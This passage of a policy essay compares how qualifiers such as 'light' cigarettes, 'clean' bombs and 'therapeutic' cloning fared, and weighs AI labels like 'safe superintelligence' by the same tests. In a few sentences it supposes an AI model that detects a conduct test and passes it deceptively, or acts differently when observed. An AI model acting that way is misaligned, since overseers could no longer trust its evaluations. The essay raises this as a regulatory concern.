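Tobacco companies faced an emerging norm against their whole business. After the US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, many smokers thought about quitting. Manufacturers offered them cigarettes with less tar, marketed as "light", "mild" or "low tar". A 1970s magazine advertisement for the True brand presented switching as an alternative to quitting: "I decided to either quit or smoke True. I smoke True."

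Unlike the makers of the clean bomb, the cigarette companies could cite a public measurement. From 1967 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, published tar figures from a machine that "smoked" every brand the same way, taking a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute. Light cigarettes did score lower, largely because manufacturers had put tiny holes in the filters that let in air and diluted the smoke.

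People smoke differently from the machine because they want a certain amount of nicotine. When the smoke is thin, they take bigger or more frequent puffs, inhale more deeply or smoke another cigarette, which researchers call compensation. Many also covered the holes with their fingers or lips. A smoker who took a 50-millilitre puff every half minute would draw in nearly three times as much smoke per minute as the machine did, which could easily cancel out the benefit of a cigarette labelled as having half the tar. A 2001 review by the US National Cancer Institute found no convincing evidence that the changes in cigarette design had benefited public health.

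In August 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the leading American cigarette manufacturers had violated racketeering law. She found that they had known about compensation for decades and had promoted light cigarettes to keep people from quitting, and she ordered them to stop using the descriptors. An appeals court largely upheld her ruling in 2009. The European Union had already banned such words in 2003, and an American law banned them from June 2010.

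The label had worked very well by the companies' own standards, helping them keep worried customers for some forty years. When the wording was eventually banned, the cigarettes stayed on sale. Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold, and smokers had no trouble finding them.

### What separates survival from failure

| Name | What outsiders could check | Main promoters | Use that people valued | Outcome |
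|---|---|---|---|---|
| "clean" bomb | Share of energy from fission, but only with secret data | The bomb's makers | Little; the armed forces wanted lighter bombs | Tests suspended in 1958 |
| "peaceful" explosions | Place and size, though not purpose | Weapons laboratories | Canals and harbours that nobody built | An exception in 1970, excluded by the 1996 treaty |
| "therapeutic" cloning | Whether anyone implants the embryo | Researchers and patients' groups | Hope of treatment for serious diseases | Legal in some countries |
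| "light" cigarettes | Tar, as measured by a machine | Manufacturers | An alternative to quitting | Words banned, products still sold |

Having a distinction that outsiders can check seems to matter most, but the cigarette case shows that this isn't enough. The tar figures were public, precise and official, but they measured something that had little to do with the harm. A useful check has to track what people fear. Checking whether a cloned embryo has been implanted works almost perfectly for people who object to cloned babies, but it doesn't help those who object to destroying embryos, and countries where that second objection prevailed banned both kinds of cloning.

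The comparison between cloning and nuclear explosions suggests that a permitted version is much easier to defend if producing it doesn't also produce the forbidden one. In both cases, the two versions began with the same object. But a laboratory that clones an embryo for research has to take another step to produce a baby, while a country that sets off a peaceful nuclear explosion has already learned how to make a bomb.

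It also helps if someone other than the seller wants the exception. Patients with Parkinson's disease had no laboratory to protect, and legislators listened to them. This condition is less clear-cut than the first, because the scientists who promoted therapeutic cloning wanted to do the research themselves, and governments without nuclear weapons insisted on Article V. Those governments' support got peaceful nuclear explosions into a treaty, but the idea did not last once they saw that it had few uses.

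The value of the use is the weakest of the three conditions, because demand can keep a product on the market without making its name true. Millions of smokers valued light cigarettes, but the label still failed once the facts became known.

### The three AI labels by these standards

"Safe" has one advantage that the clean bomb never had, because people with nothing to sell also want superintelligence to be safe. The Statement on Superintelligence makes safety a condition for lifting its proposed ban. A truly safe superintelligence could also be enormously useful. But the company's claim has no outside check. The Atomic Energy Commission was in a similar position in 1958, when it said it had made progress but wouldn't let outsiders examine the debris. The Commission had good reasons for secrecy, and the company may too, since its methods could help a careless competitor.

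The case for Safe Superintelligence also includes the most awkward argument for the clean bomb, that the activity that worries people must continue before it can be made safe. Teller said that only more testing could make testing harmless, and Sutskever thinks people must see powerful AI before they can prepare for it. Any developer could make this argument, however dangerous its work, so regulators would need some way to tell when it had stopped being true.

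Meta's "personal" label is closer to "light" on cigarettes. Anyone can check part of what it claims, such as whether Meta has released a model's weights or how many people use its agent, but this is little evidence of whether anyone could control the system. The label could still attract independent supporters, since digital rights groups favour open models for their own reasons and many people would like a capable assistant. Such support might protect the product for years, as it did cigarettes, without getting it an exemption from a ban on superintelligence.

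For "humanist", the answer depends on which version Microsoft means. A medical system that had never acquired the skills for other work would be like the research embryo, because turning it into a general superintelligence would take much more work. A general model that Microsoft has only trained or instructed to stay within medicine is more like the peaceful explosive, because its holder already has most of what a ban would be meant to prevent. And a model that could detect a test of Microsoft's code of conduct could pass it as easily as ventilated cigarettes passed smoking-machine tests.

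Lawmakers who wanted to exempt some systems would probably drop the companies' adjectives for more specific criteria. The 1976 treaty defined "peaceful" by location and yield in kilotons, and the British law on cloning defined "reproductive" by a single physical act. For AI, the criteria might be how much computing power a developer uses, whether a system can reach the internet or whether it can start a task without a person's approval. OpenAI's proposed measure, perplexity, is another possible criterion, but it could fail as the tar figures did, by missing abilities that models gain in later training. A developer that expected a ban and wanted to survive it would do better to argue for one of these measures than for an adjective. None of the three companies tied its label to such a measure at launch.

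### Where the comparison breaks down

Hydrogen bombs already existed when people argued about clean bombs, and Dolly the sheep had already been cloned when they argued about therapeutic cloning. Some of the promises were still speculative, since Eisenhower's "absolutely clean" bomb was never built and scientists didn't derive stem cells from cloned human embryos until 2013. But nobody disputed what a hydrogen bomb or a clone was. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet and has no agreed definition, so critics of "safe superintelligence" have to contest the term "superintelligence" as well as the claim that it's safe. A bomb's fission share also stays the same whether or not anyone measures it, so even a secret bomb is easier to assess than a system that may act differently when observed.

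The harm from a false label also differs. Removing "light" from cigarette packets took about forty years, and smokers died throughout that time, but the harm was gradual enough for researchers to measure it and for a court to act. If a "safe" superintelligence turned out to be uncontrollable, there might be no chance to sue. That would justify asking for proof before the first sale, as medicines regulators do, but it also makes the proof much harder to obtain.

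The four cases were chosen because their names became notorious, so they will also make such names look less durable than they are. "Unleaded" petrol, for example, began with the same kind of qualifier. Chemists could measure the lead, doctors and environmental agencies wanted it removed, and drivers still needed fuel. Most countries banned leaded petrol, and unleaded became so standard that many drivers now just call it petrol.
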